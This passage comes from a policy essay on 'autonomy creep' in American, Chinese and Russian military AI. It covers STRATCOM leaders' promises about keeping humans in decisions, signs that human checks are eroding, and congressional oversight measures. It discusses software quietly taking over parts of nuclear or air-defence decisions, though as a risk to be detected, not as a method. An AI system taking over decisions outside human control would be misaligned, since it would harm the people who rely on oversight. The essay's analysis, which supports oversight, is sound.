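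The published mission does not cover who approves the use of force. Creating a command is an open decision, and officials could use the command to strengthen human control by setting one standard for all the services. The new job descriptions for robotics careers will be an early test. If they give one specialist dozens of armed drones and no set time for checking targets, they will be a visible sign that crews are shrinking.

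Other parts of the American military face the same choice:

- The Air Force's plans depend on AI agents, which will need new doctrine, training and permissions, according to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*. Written permissions would be a good thing, because someone has to sign them.
- For the Golden Dome missile defence, military leaders want AI to speed up decisions, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports. A published response time for the system would show whether they have left room for a person.

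### Strategic Command in 2024 and 2026

General Anthony Cotton (2024), as head of Strategic Command, said in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" with AI. He promised to keep "a human decision in the loop" and never to let AI make decisions for leaders. In remarks a few weeks later, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he denied that the headquarters had, or ever would have, a machine like the one that controls nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

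By March 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was calling AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission, in a statement that the Arms Control Association quotes. In August he told the conference that AI would not replace humans for key decisions and that the country should develop it in a way that "preserves human judgment", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also described tools that would flag changes before an analyst could see them and quickly model missions for leaders. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) also reports a warning that adversaries could use AI to "compress decision timelines".

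The missing phrase "in the loop" may mean little, because Cotton's speech survives as a full transcript, while the accounts of Correll's are news reports, and "key decisions" is a reporter's paraphrase. The promise has hardly changed, but the software has gone from a tool in development to an integral part of the work. Tools that model missions and suggest options are also the hard case of ranking software, so even a sincere promise about the final decision does not show how much the software influences it.

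Cotton came close to describing autonomy creep in 2024, when asking for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Cotton also wanted to move away from manual data entry. This automation is useful, but it removes a person who might notice an absurd figure while typing it in.

### China and Russia

The evidence from China consists mostly of statements and writings. At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, China proposed restricting only weapons that combine several features, including no human control during the whole process and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition, even if its operator understood little about it. In an essay in the 2010s, the Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui described a battlefield "singularity" at which the human mind could no longer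 keep pace with machine combat. His essay is not doctrine, and American officers have written similar things.

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses an onboard AI computer to search for and select targets. Ukraine has a motive to stress the danger, but its engineers had wreckage to examine. The parts show what the drone can do, but not how often its operators let it choose the target. In nuclear warning, the deliberate removal of the operators' own channel from the Soviet satellite system is the best-documented case of a state taking out a human check.

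This fragmentary evidence does not show that China or Russia has gone further than the United States. Both publish far fewer budgets, audits and test reports, and neither has an independent legislature to demand them, so the same change would produce less public evidence there.

### What is visible and what secrecy hides

The table shows how far public evidence supports each sign in the American armed forces at the end of 2026.

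| Sign | Conventional forces and air defence | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Response times that no person could meet | Partly visible: pressure to cut cycle times, few published limits | Unknown |
| Defaults that act on silence | Visible in air defence, by open decision | None known for launch |
| Wording from "in" to "on" the loop | Proposed in the JAPCC paper | Not visible in official promises |
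| Widening exemptions | Visible: the 2023 revision and the waiver board | Unknown |
| Exercises in automatic mode | Partly visible: funding favours AI | Unknown |
| Fewer operators | Unknown until the new job descriptions appear | Unknown |
| Approval moved to lower ranks | Visible for some strikes, to people | Present arrangements are secret |
| Rare overrides | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lost manual ability | Unknown | Early hint: less manual data entry |

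The signs that appear in rules and incentives are the easiest to see, because officials write rules and incentives down. The signs that remain unknown mostly concern what crews do, which is where autonomy creep would cause harm. The Iran campaign is a partial exception, because journalists learned that staff had ignored warnings about old target data.

In nuclear command, the lack of visible signs is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that software has quietly taken over part of a decision. If such a change would become public only one time in five, and a false sign would appear one time in twenty when nothing had changed, finding no sign lowers the estimate only to about 26 per cent. In air defence, where a mistake can bring down an aircraft in public, a change might become public four times in five,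 and finding no sign would lower the estimate to about 8 per cent. The contrast between the two fields is realistic, though the exact figures are not measured.

The armed forces modernise the many separate parts of American nuclear command gradually over many years, as a contractor explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). As Agahi notes, early warning is already partly automated, so further automation would look like an ordinary upgrade. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, which may cover some of these systems.

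Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements between states that would turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Such agreements may take years, but Congress can act sooner. Its armed services committees can see secret material, and could ask how many planted errors crews caught in the past year, how many decisions each operator handled in an hour, and how often crews trained without the software. A new unified combatant command needs a law, so Congress could make those figures a condition of its approval, although the November memo notes that without a law the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".
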